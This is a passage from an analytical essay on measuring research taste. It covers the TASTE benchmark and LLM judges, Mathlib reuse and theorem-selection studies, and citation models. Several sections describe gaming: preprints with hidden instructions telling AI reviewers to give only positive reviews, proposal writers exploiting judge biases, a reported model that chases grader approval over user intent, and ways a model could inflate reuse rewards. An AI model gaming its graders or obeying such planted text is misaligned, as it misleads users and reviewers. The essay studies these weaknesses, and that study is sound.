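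Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Many other disagreements were more fundamental. Researchers had different expectations about, say, how well a technique would generalise (23%), or they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently (21%). Kuhn described this last kind of disagreement among scientists choosing between theories, who share criteria but weigh them differently.

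The proposals may also have been unusually hard to rank. They came from one model and answered similar questions, and Opus 4.6 had already graded drafts over several rounds and kept the best. Conference submissions vary far more in quality, which makes it easier for reviewers to agree.

### What 77% agreement means

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers agreed with the answers 77% of the time.

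This figure describes how often experts agree when one of them is sure that there is a large difference. For proposals in general, experts in this study agreed about half the time. Filtering for large gaps raises agreement even if nobody's judgment improves. Suppose that two experts' views of the gap between proposals have a correlation of 0.3. They would rank 60% of all pairs the same way. Among pairs where the first expert sees a gap two standard deviations wide, they would agree on about 74%.

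Such a filter is fine in an evaluation signal, because a test needs answers that are probably right. A model should get the clear cases right before anyone trusts it with the unclear ones. But the result doesn't show that experts' taste is 77% accurate, because the test used no later outcomes. If experts share a mistaken belief about which techniques will work, a judge has to share it to get a perfect score.

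Even a judge with perfect taste would score below 100%, because the researchers who set the answers can be wrong. We can estimate the perfect judge's score by assuming that each proposal has a true quality, and that the researcher who set the answer and the one who checked it were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. Under those assumptions, 77% agreement would mean that each researcher was right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match the set answers about 87% of the time.

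The method of estimating human agreement adds some uncertainty. Many pairs combine proposals that answered different questions, and often no one outside the original discussion had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score at random for each proposal from the two researchers in the other pair, then compared the results. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which they could find another researcher who had scored both proposals. The 77% figure rests on 85 pairs, so its margin of error is about nine points either way, or more because the same proposals appear repeatedly.

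The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions, or six minutes per proposal, and then about four minutes to discuss each one. A decision to commit a colleague to four months of work would normally get more than ten minutes' thought. The test therefore measures first impressions, perhaps improved by a short conversation. We don't know whether the researchers would agree more after a day with the relevant literature. More time would presumably remove the misreadings, but they might still have different expectations about techniques.

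### How the models performed

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' answers 60% of the time. Most of the others scored close to chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. The margin of error for each model is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from chance to nearly the human estimate.

Picking the best of many models inflates the result. If 19 people each answered 92 questions by tossing a coin, we should expect the luckiest to score about 60%. Two results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

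That second result implies that Fable 5 got only about four of the remaining 18 pairs right. In these pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Much of the models' apparent lack of taste here thus came from favoring proposals that followed the prompt.

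Progress on other tasks has not reliably carried over to this one. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences between models within that range mean little.

The comparison with people is also not quite fair. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague before answering, while each model worked alone. The models did not look up earlier work, and they typically used a few hundred to a few thousand tokens (word fragments) per answer. The results support the conclusion that models working alone predicted these labels less well than researchers who had discussed the proposals.

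Models have done much better on tests that score experimental results instead of agreement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) fixes the research problem, lets a model or a human expert decide which experiments to run, and has a separate coding agent run them. On eight machine learning tasks, the best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same performance (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

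The two benchmarks measure different parts of taste. Sherburn's definition of research taste includes choosing an interesting problem, but TasteVal does not test this, whereas the success of a proposal in TASTE depends largely on it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar split in political science, where the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions. Part of this difference may come from how the two skills are measured, because an experiment's results show its quality within days, while the quality of a question is still a matter of opinion.

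### Language models in place of experts

Expert time is expensive, and training a reward model takes thousands of pairs. Ten researchers produced 92 usable pairs for TASTE. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares ideas in place of a human expert.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 open problems in mathematics* (2026) draws on a pool of 1,273 problems. Language models compared the problems in pairs, and a statistical model combined their verdicts into one ranking. Verdicts from OpenAI's models and Claude get full weight, those from the GLM models get 95% weight, and those from DeepSeek get 90%. ProofAtlas describes these weights as modelling choices, not measured accuracies, and says the ranking is not an expert consensus.

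The models ranked problems by how significant a solution would be, how central the problem is to its field and how far it reaches into others, but also by fame and practical impact. Including fame makes the ranking hard to interpret as a measure of fruitfulness. Language models are trained on a century of mathematicians' remarks about the Riemann hypothesis, so they can rank it highly by repeating what experts have said. The list might therefore be a decent summary of published opinion about famous problems, but it gives much less reason to trust the models on a conjecture posed last week, where a substitute for experts would be most useful.

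ProofAtlas gives uncertainty ranges for its ranks, calculated by refitting the ranking 1,000 times on resampled comparisons. These ranges measure how much a rank depends on which comparisons the models made, but they don't detect mistakes that all the models share. If every model overrates problems with a famous name, more comparisons will narrow the ranges without reducing the bias. Mixing model families helps when their errors differ. Mishra and colleagues found that a pool of four models matched the spread of human ratings about as well as a second group of people did, while pairing OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 gave one of the worst matches.

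Anyone who wants to use an LLM judge should first compare it with experts on the same kind of idea. The comparison can cover a single quality, such as novelty. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a benchmark for novelty from the research institute Ai2 and an automated way of building new test sets. Agreement with experts only shows that a judge matches another signal. Later sections cover HindSight, which compares LLM judges with subsequent research, and a judge trained on citations that also predicts review scores.

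### Gaming human and machine judges

Authors have an incentive to write for their reviewers, and some ways of doing so take little effort. In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two abstracts of real papers, one of which had an added sentence with a meaningless equation. Participants from the humanities and social sciences rated the research more highly when the abstract included the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. Expertise thus protects reviewers against some tricks of style. But few reviewers are experts in everything they read, and several of the TASTE researchers rated proposals from outside their own areas.

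An author's reputation affects expert ratings more than an equation does. In an experiment published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper, co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name.

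Applicants can also choose topics to please reviewers. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 medical researchers assess 15 anonymous proposals and found that the researchers gave lower scores to proposals that combined ideas in unusual ways. An applicant can therefore do better by staying close to what reviewers already know. If many applicants do so, a fashionable topic will attract high ratings and more proposals, and the ratings will look like independent evidence of its promise.

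LLM judges have given authors a more direct way to influence ratings. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints whose authors had hidden instructions to AI systems, such as to give only a positive review, in white or tiny type. A human reviewer who pasted such a paper into a chatbot might have passed on the result without seeing the instruction. Hidden text is fairly easy to remove, but the visible text can also exploit an LLM judge's biases.

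The TASTE results show some of these habits. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. An author can't exploit this if the tester tries both orders, as Baig and colleagues did. But if a judge overvalues answers to the prompt, an author can easily exploit that by restating the prompt and promising to address every part. When the models were given examples of earlier ratings, they often checked for the techniques that particular researchers preferred. A proposal writer trained against such a judge would learn to mention those techniques.

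Reinforcement learning can find such weaknesses without anyone intending it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where this differs from what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, not a measurement, but one would expect such behavior from heavy training against imperfect graders.

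In TASTE, a score of 1 meant that a proposal was comparable to a typical language model's output, and a score of 5 meant that it was comparable to a full-time safety researcher's. These definitions helped ten people use the numbers in the same way. If the scores were used for training, though, they would partly reward a language model for sounding like a safety researcher, which is much easier to learn than coming up with ideas as good as a researcher's. Chenglei Si and colleagues, whose work a later section covers, found that ratings of AI-written ideas fell more than those of human ideas after people had carried the ideas out.

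### What blinding, discussion and confidence filters can repair

Hiding the author's name removes the most obvious reputation cue, and the 2022 experiment shows how much difference this can make. It works less well when the paper is already online or the topic reveals the author. Blinding also can't hide the fame of a well-known problem from a judge that has to read the problem statement, and it can't remove cues from style or fashion, which are in the text.

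Through discussion, reviewers can correct misreadings and learn about earlier work. In TASTE, misreadings, unfamiliarity with earlier work, confusing text and ambiguity about the question together accounted for 37% of disagreements. Discussion is less likely to settle the 44% that came from different expectations or different weights. In those cases, two reviewers may still agree on a score because one is more persuasive, so it was sensible to check each pair against people who had not taken part in the discussion. Even that check cannot detect a belief that everyone in the field shares.

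A confidence filter removes guesses but also discards much of the data. Experts are likely to feel most confident about familiar kinds of proposal, so the filter will tend to remove strange ones, including any that would have turned out to be unusually fruitful. A reward model trained on the remaining data would learn from the easiest comparisons but would then have to score every idea that a generator produced, including those that no expert felt confident about.

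## What mathematicians single out and what they reuse

Surveying experts is slow, and their answers depend on the question. Mathematicians also show their judgment in their ordinary work when they single out certain results. Contributors to Mathlib often list a file's main results at the top. Other people put theorems on lists of famous results, name them, or state them in a paper's introduction. Reuse is a different signal, because a later proof can depend on an earlier result whether or not anyone finds that result interesting.

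Reuse can suggest that an idea is fruitful, since fruitful ideas make further work possible, but proofs also reuse many things that nobody would call fruitful. In *AI and artistic taste*, an online discussion among Lean users, Johan Commelin (2021) guessed that 95% of Mathlib was boring helper material. Commelin wanted an AI that could tell main results from helper lemmas, and warned that a random sample of Mathlib would teach a model the wrong idea of what to aim for.

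### Counting reuse in a dependency graph

In a dependency graph, each definition or result has an arrow to every earlier item that it uses. The simplest measure of reuse is the direct use count, which is the number of arrows that arrive at an item. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, also considers how important the users are. Each item starts with one point and receives 85% of the score of every item that uses it. If an item uses several others, it divides this contribution equally among them:

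score(i) = 1 + 0.85 × Σ score(j) / n(j)

The sum covers every item j that uses i, and n(j) is the number of items that j uses. Dividing each score by the total turns it into a share.

Consider a library with a definition D, a lemma L, a trivial helper lemma H and three theorems, A, B and C:

| Item | What it uses | Direct use count | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | L | 0 | 1.00 |
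| C | L and H | 0 | 1.00 |
| H | nothing | 1 | 1.43 |
| L | D | 3 | 3.13 |
| D | nothing | 1 | 3.66 |

L receives full contributions from A and B and half of one from C, so its score is 1 + 0.85 × 2.5 = 3.125. D's only user is L, so D scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.125 ≈ 3.66, more than L. H also has only one user but scores less than half as much as D.

### Useful lemmas that nobody had named

Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, used such graphs to look for good lemmas that people had overlooked. One of their sources was Flyspeck, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Flyspeck had 23,323 named theorems, but the computer's record of the proofs contained about 1.7 billion steps, each of which establishes a statement that could have been a lemma.

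Kaliszyk and Urban's most successful formula for the quality of a lemma was U × D / S. U counts the routes by which named theorems depend on the lemma, D measures how much the lemma itself depends on, and S is the number of symbols in its statement. A lemma therefore scores highly if it is useful, hard to prove again from scratch, and short. They gave automated provers the highest-scoring lemmas and counted how many known theorems the provers could then prove. In the smaller HOL Light library, the provers proved 59% with this formula, 49% when the score depended on U but not D, and 46% when it depended on D but not U.

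Their tests also show how easily hindsight can inflate such results. The provers solved 63.1% of the HOL Light theorems without new lemmas. With new lemmas, they solved 76.5% when they could use those that first appeared in the human proof of the theorem they were attempting, but only 66.2% when those were excluded. The strictest test, on a tenth of the theorems, scored lemmas using only earlier proofs. The success rate rose from 61.7% to 64.8%, so past use does help predict future use, though the gain was small.

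More lemmas did not always help. On Flyspeck, the provers solved 29% of the test theorems with the named theorems alone, 37% with the best 60,000 lemmas added, and 21% with all of the roughly one million candidates. *DreamProver* (2026) reports the same effect in a system based on language models. The system solved 55 problems with no library and 76 with a library built in a single pass. Without the step that groups related lemmas, the library grew too large and the system solved only 53. Each extra lemma makes the good ones harder to find, and a use count doesn't measure this effect.

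### The most used items in Mathlib

In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted Mathlib's dependency graph as of February 2026, which had 308,129 items and 8.4 million dependencies between them. The most used item, with 89,936 direct uses, is the device that lets Lean read a numeral such as 2 as a number of the right type. The second, with 69,580, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a basic tool of number theory, is not in the top 100.

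One reason is that Lean inserts 74% of the arrows automatically. PageRank only partly corrects for this. It ranks the rule for constructing a category first, because nearly 60,000 items in category theory depend on it, but its top ten still includes several pieces of Lean's machinery. Counting only the items that introduce a new type of object gives a more sensible ranking, headed by categories, the real numbers and topological spaces. Use counts seem more informative for concepts than for theorems.

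At the other end of the scale, 45% of the theorems in Mathlib are not used by any other item in the library. Some of these are copies, since Mathlib automatically generates an additive version of many theorems about multiplication. Projects outside Mathlib may use some of these theorems, so a count of zero does not prove that a theorem is useless.

Mathlib contributors can label a result either "theorem" or "lemma". Lean treats the two labels identically, so choosing "theorem" is a small way of singling out a result. This choice is only loosely related to later reuse. Li and colleagues found that results labelled "theorem" had 5.2 direct uses on average, compared with 3.5 for those labelled "lemma". But 48,177 "theorems" had no uses, while one "lemma", that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, had 15,574.

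### Predicting what people single out

The most thorough study of selection is by Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, who asked whether a model could predict which theorems people would single out. The main test covered 237,115 hand-written theorems in Mathlib and used three labels:

- **Marked:** the documentation of the theorem's file gives it as a main result. There were 3,205 such theorems.
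- **Listed:** the theorem is on one of four lists kept alongside Mathlib, which include 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- **Named:** the theorem's documentation calls it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There were 1,684 of these.

The labels barely overlap. Of the theorems with at least one of any two labels, between 3% and 10% have both.

Gangloff described each theorem by 15 ex-ante features, which anyone can compute once the theorem has a proof. Some describe the statement: its length, the number of hypotheses, how unlikely it is under a language model, and how far it differs from earlier results. Others describe the proof: its size, the longest chain of results beneath it, how many subfields it draws on, and the ratio of its length to the statement's (a later section covers this ratio as a reward). A separate group of features, including direct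 use counts and PageRank, measures later use. The model converts each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, then adds up the percentiles using weights learned from the labels.

Gangloff measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a theorem people singled out higher than one they did not, when both are drawn at random from the same subfield. It is therefore pairwise accuracy on such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

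| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use only | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Ratio of proof length to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of results beneath the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| LLM judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Ex-ante features and this judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

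These scores are good but would not make a reliable filter, because main results are rare. With an AUROC of 0.78, a main result in a subfield with 10,000 other theorems would, on average, rank below about 2,200 of them.

Later use did not detectably improve predictions of which theorems were selected. Adding it to the features available before anybody had used a theorem changed the scores by at most 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero.

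The LLM judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, which rated each theorem from 0 to 9 without seeing its name. When it could also read the proof, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on listed ones. Gangloff attributes that lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. A stronger current model might beat the features on all three groups, so their tie with this judge is weak evidence of how they would compare with today's best judges.

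### How much of the judgment is shared

The three labels come from different practices: writing documentation, curating lists and naming theorems. Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three labels and compared its predictions with those of weights fitted to each label separately. For marked theorems, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the separate weights 0.783. Guessing would score 0.5, so the shared weights keep 91% of the improvement over guessing (0.258 out of 0.283). They keep 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

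The shared weights favour theorems with a long proof relative to the statement, a deep chain of earlier results, and ingredients from several subfields. They also favour novelty and explicit hypotheses. They count against theorems that closely resemble the results their proofs use.

Weights fitted to each subfield separately predicted slightly worse than pooled ones, which suggests that subfields weigh this particular list of properties similarly. This is weak evidence against Gowers's two cultures, because the list leaves out much of what Gowers described, such as whether a proof teaches a method that works elsewhere. Combinatorialists and algebraists may still differ on those qualities. Individual authors, however, have small but stable preferences among the listed properties. Gangloff estimated these twice for each of 500 authors, from separate halves of their papers, and the two estimates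 resembled each other four to six times as closely as estimates from random sets of papers in the author's field.

The shared weights also partly worked on two libraries by other communities. On Metamath's list of famous theorems, they scored 0.769, against 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath. They scored 0.416, worse than guessing, on results that have names in Metamath but are not named after a person, such as the commutative law. These results have short proofs and build on few layers of earlier results, but a great deal of mathematics relies on them.

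### Definitions follow a different pattern

Mathlib also marks 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main definitions. Later use was the best predictor of which ones are marked, with an AUROC of 0.677. The ex-ante features reached 0.609 and the judge 0.549. Weights that Gangloff had learned from theorems scored 0.522, so a model that recognises important theorems does little better than chance at recognising important definitions.

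This may be because people value a theorem for what it establishes and a definition for what it lets them do. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the rest of a file is usually about its main definition and so contains many of that definition's uses.

Gangloff also tested whether the form of a definition predicts how much it will be used. For 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024, the ex-ante features added nothing to a forecast of later use that already included current use. They barely helped to identify the definitions whose use would grow fastest. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a model to invent concepts, because foresight would be most valuable in choosing definitions. Less obvious features may work better.

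### Papers, forecasts and close variants

Most mathematics is not in a formal library, so Gangloff repeated the study on about 384,000 results from 20,144 papers posted between 2010 and 2018. Each result was labeled by whether the paper's introduction stated it, and was compared with other results in the same paper. Features of the statement scored 0.529, barely better than guessing, while features of the proof scored 0.626 and the judge scored 0.669. This task is harder because the other theorems in a paper are already a selected group. Informal proofs also leave most of their dependencies implicit, so some of the best features are unavailable.

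Two tests concerned selections that people made later. Gangloff trained a model on Mathlib's curated lists as they stood at four dates and tried to predict which other theorems curators would add. The features scored 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge 0.85 to 0.89. Many of the additions were classics such as Roth's theorem, which mathematicians had admired for decades, so the task was mostly to predict when curators would add them.

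The second test is closer to research. Gangloff looked for sentences in later papers that cite a specific result, such as "Theorem 3.2" of an earlier paper, and tried to predict which of the earlier paper's results would be cited this way. The features scored 0.569, the judge 0.591, and both together 0.601. A simpler predictor, which used only whether a result was stated in the introduction and whether it was called a theorem, a proposition or a lemma, scored higher, at 0.625. Adding the features and the judge raised this by 0.025. The labels contain errors because Gangloff had to infer how each paper numbered its results. These errors would tend to lower all the scores.

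The language models did not seem to be relying on memory. Both the features and the judge predicted the authors' choices better on 1,418 papers posted after the models' release than on the older papers.

The last test matters most for training. A language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases, weaker versions and needless generalisations, of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. An automated prover confirmed that the variants were true. The full set of features ranked the real theorem above its variants in 55% of the groups, compared with 34% for the judge and 21% for guessing. But much of this success came from a leak. One feature measured how surprising a theorem was in light of the text before it in the file, and authors write that text to lead up to the theorem they chose. Without such features, the figure fell to 33%.

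Even that remainder seems to be an artefact. When Gangloff trained the weights without examples of special cases, they scored the special case above the real theorem in 84% of pairs. They were fitted to how the language model writes certain kinds of variant, not to what makes a theorem worth stating. A program that generates mathematics will produce thousands of such variants, so a reward model that cannot reject them would be of little use.

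### From "singled out" to "fruitful"

Gangloff uses selection as a proxy for what mathematicians find interesting and does not claim that it measures fruitfulness. There is some separate evidence that selection also indicates fruitfulness. Later papers are more likely to cite the results that authors put in their introductions, and results labelled "theorem" in Mathlib have more uses than those labelled "lemma".

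Both relationships are weak, and singling out a result may partly cause its reuse. Many readers get no further than the introduction, so they cite what they find there. Gangloff lists other distortions. A famous author's results attract more attention, a theorem is named after the first person to prove it, and a curriculum includes theorems that are easy to teach.

Later use adds nothing to the ex-ante features when predicting which theorems people single out. Perhaps the features already capture whatever makes a theorem fruitful, or perhaps people single out theorems for reasons that have little to do with later use. The table favours the second explanation, because later use alone predicts selection rather poorly. Main results often come at the end of a line of argument, and people value them as conclusions. If people select theorems for this reason, a model trained on selection would learn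 to recognise impressive conclusions and would undervalue results that later work builds on.

Such a model could miss the method of approximating large networks, which began as a lemma in the proof of Szemerédi's theorem and proved very useful elsewhere. Mathematicians singled out the theorem itself, the main result of Szemerédi's 1975 paper. Measuring reuse would eventually have revealed the lemma's value, but not the value of Erdős's coin-tossing argument, since later authors borrow that method without citing the theorem he proved with it.

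### How to inflate reuse and selection

Anyone rewarded for reuse can raise their score by splitting one lemma into many. Suppose L in the six-item library is divided into four steps, each of which uses the one before. The mathematics is the same, and the three theorems still use only the last step, but the direct use count of the whole argument rises from three to six. Its share of the total PageRank score rises even more, from 28% to 62%.

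Splitting a proof into separate lemmas is sometimes worthwhile. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) describes a three-part proof in which only the middle part needs a restrictive assumption. Stating the parts as separate lemmas, rather than one large one, lets other people reuse the first and last where the assumption fails and see which part to improve. A rule that penalized every split would therefore discourage good exposition.

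A program can also inflate its count of uses easily with trivial helper lemmas. For example, it can state that x + 0 = x for each new kind of object it introduces and then use that fact in every proof. Mathlib contains many such lemmas because they help Lean simplify expressions, so their presence alone does not show that a program is gaming the count.

A model can also inflate the reuse of its own definitions, for example by inventing one and generating a thousand theorems about it. Excluding the model's own work from the count would remove the crudest version of this. But if many mathematicians use the same model, the definitions it tends to produce will turn up in papers by apparently independent authors. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, imagine an agent that adds its discoveries to its own knowledge and repeats the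 process without limit. They sensibly require independent criteria for judging what it selects, including human evaluation.

Systems that build their own libraries may currently store lemmas that they don't reuse. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas as it solves competition problems. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found that it used relevant lemmas, but found no evidence that it reused them across problems. One stored lemma states that x² + y² + x²y² + 1 is at least 1 for real x and y, which few other problems would require. To avoid overcounting reuse, *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) counts it only from the second solution in which a lemma appears, and separates verbatim use from cases where a solution contains a lemma's name but a substantially different statement.

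A model can also game selection by calling all its results main results. A reward based on Gangloff's features would be only slightly harder to fool. The shared weights favour long proofs, deep chains and ingredients from several subfields, so a model could raise its score by proving a simple fact through an unnecessary detour. Among human authors, these features correlate with substance because people seldom take such detours on purpose.

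### Measuring what would be lost

A counterfactual measure asks how much longer later proofs would become if somebody removed an item from the library. Suppose that u proofs use a lemma whose own proof has length p and whose statement has length s. Without the lemma, each of the u proofs would have to contain a copy of the argument. The lemma therefore saves

(u − 1) × p − s

If L has a 40-line proof and a two-line statement, using it three times saves 2 × 40 − 2 = 78 lines. The helper H has a one-line proof, a one-line statement and one use, so it makes the library a line longer. Splitting L into four ten-line steps, each with a two-line statement, reduces the saving from 78 lines to 72, so neither trick increases the measured saving.

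*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) applied a similar test to 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of machine-written proofs. It compared each proof with a version in which the proof of every intermediate claim was written out wherever the claim was used. Intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's collection longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The machine-written proofs also achieved only 31% of the reduction in length available from proving each repeated piece once, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Automated proof tools explain part of that gap. Among proofs that did not call any, the figures were 55% for the machine-written proofs and 86% for Mathlib. Judging intermediate claims by a raw count of their uses would credit even those that don't shorten the proofs.

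The same test can be reversed by adding an item and rewriting the library. *REFACTOR* (2024) describes a model that learned from human proofs which parts to extract as separate theorems. Rewriting Metamath's library with 16 of its new theorems changed the proofs of 14,092 of the 27,220 theorems, and each new theorem saved about 2,026 proof steps on average. The model had learned only to imitate people's choices about what to state separately, not to shorten the library, so those choices must carry some information about reuse.

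How useful a counterfactual measure is depends on its details. Kaliszyk and Urban tried counting arrows instead of length. If five theorems each depend on the same four facts, there are 20 arrows, and a lemma that combines the facts reduces them to nine. Lemmas chosen by this count helped the provers less than those chosen by U × D / S, perhaps because the count ignores how hard a lemma is to prove. Li and colleagues removed the 30 items with the highest PageRank one at a time, and no removal disconnected more than six items from the rest of the graph. The removed items may still be necessary, because a proof that loses a step can stay connected to the graph through its other steps.

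Removing one item at a time also gives misleading results when items overlap. If a library contains two versions of the same lemma, deleting either one has almost no effect, while deleting both could have a large effect. The four pieces of L also have to be removed together, so someone must decide which items count as one idea. The result also depends on the available tools. Once an automated prover can derive a lemma in one line, removing the lemma has very little effect, even if the idea behind it is as important as before.

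A model could still make a definition look useful by generating a thousand worthless theorems that use it, since all of them would be longer without it. One defence is to measure how much the definition shortens only a set of later proofs fixed in advance, such as those of Mathlib's existing theorems. But the model would then get no credit for an idea whose value lies in questions that nobody has asked yet.

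## Citation counts, their growth over time and their manipulation

The measures of reuse in the last section require computer-readable proofs, which most of mathematics and nearly all of science lack. There, citations are the usual record of reuse. A citation count includes every citing paper, whether its author cites the work because the argument depends on it, to sketch the background, out of courtesy to a colleague or likely referee, or to say that it is wrong. In 1975 Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified the references in 30 theoretical physics papers and judged about two-fifths of them perfunctory and one in seven negative.

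Raw counts are also misleading when compared across fields. Suppose mathematics papers average 4 citations in their first three years and biomedical papers average 20. Then 12 citations in that time is three times the average for a mathematics paper but below average for a biomedical one. The usual correction is to divide a paper's count by the average for papers from the same field and year. This also removes the advantage older papers have from collecting citations for longer, but it doesn't make early counts a reliable guide to later ones.

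### A model of how citations accumulate

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed that three things determine how fast a paper gains citations. The first is preferential attachment: papers with many citations are easier to find, so they attract more. The second is ageing, since later work absorbs a paper's ideas and its novelty fades. The third is fitness, a number for each paper that represents how strongly researchers respond to it. Together these give the number of citations a paper has at time t after publication:

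c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, μ sets how soon its citations arrive, and σ sets how widely they are spread over time. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, so it climbs from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. The constant m is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set at 30. When Φ reaches 1, the formula gives the paper's lifetime total:

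ultimate citations = m × (e^λ − 1)

A paper with a fitness of 1 ends up with 30 × (2.718 − 1) ≈ 52 citations, and one with a fitness of 2 with 30 × (7.389 − 1) ≈ 192. Doubling the fitness multiplies the total by 3.7 because early citations attract further ones, an effect called preferential attachment. Without it, the total would only double. If the model is right, citation counts exaggerate the differences in how researchers respond to papers.

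Wang and colleagues infer a paper's fitness from its first years of citations, so fitness is not available when the paper is published. They say that it measures the community's response to the paper, not the paper's intrinsic value.

Their tests suggest that fitness is still more informative than an early count. They took papers with a fitness of about 1 from three journals of very different prestige. Those in the biology journal *Cell* gained citations fastest at first, but after 20 years the three groups had similar totals. Among papers with equal counts after two years, by contrast, the totals diverged over time.

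*Cell* also shows how counting citations over a short window can mislead. Its impact factor, which averages recent citations to a journal's articles from the previous two years, fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later. But Wang and colleagues estimated that the lifetime citations of a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 for 1996 to 573 for 2005. The citations were arriving later, so fewer fell within the window.

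To test the model's forecasts, Wang and colleagues fitted it to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers had a citation count inside the predicted range. That percentage alone doesn't show that the forecasts were precise, because a wide enough range would contain almost any count.

Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks challenged the forecasts in a comment in *Science* in 2014. When they repeated the analysis, the model assigned implausibly large parameter values to about 15% of papers, which caused enormous prediction errors. On average, the model did worse than simply using a paper's early citation count as the forecast of its later one. The model's creators replied that this was overfitting, which standard statistical methods can prevent, and that their model beat the simple forecast even without those methods.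 The exchange casts little doubt on the shape of the curve, but it shows that five years of noisy data can be too little to estimate three parameters per paper.

Guo and Suo argue in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"* (2014) that Wang and colleagues solved their equations incorrectly, and that the correct solution gives every paper zero ultimate citations. That would undermine the explanation behind the curve, but not the curve's fit to the data. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) retested the model and found remarkably good long-term predictions for two classes of papers. It also points out that researchers cite papers partly because of the journal or the authors' reputation, which models of this kind don't describe.

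Wang and colleagues report that early and late citations correlate for most papers, but that the correlation breaks down for those with the most citations in the long run. For research taste, this is the most important limitation, because it makes a five-year count least reliable for the papers that someone with good taste would most want to find.

### Late recognition

Some papers go almost unnoticed for decades and then attract a burst of citations. Anthony van Raan named them Sleeping Beauties. To measure how common they are, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) defined a "beauty coefficient" in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divided the gap between the line and the actual count by the actual count, or by 1 if the count was zero. The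 coefficient is the sum of these values.

For example, a paper might get no citations in its year of publication or the next nine years, then peak at 20 the following year. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and the coefficient is 90. A paper whose citations rose by 2 a year to the same peak would score zero.

Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 22 million papers and found no gap separating Sleeping Beauties from ordinary papers. The highest score, 11,600, went to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, whose citations began to surge in 2002. Citations of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete began to surge in 1994. An especially large number of the top cases came from physics, chemistry and mathematics.

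The burst often comes from outside the paper's own field. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. An idea's fruitfulness can depend on later events unrelated to it. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small social group, for instance, became famous some 30 years later, when network scientists began using its data to test their algorithms. Nobody could have foreseen this in 1977 without foreseeing network science.

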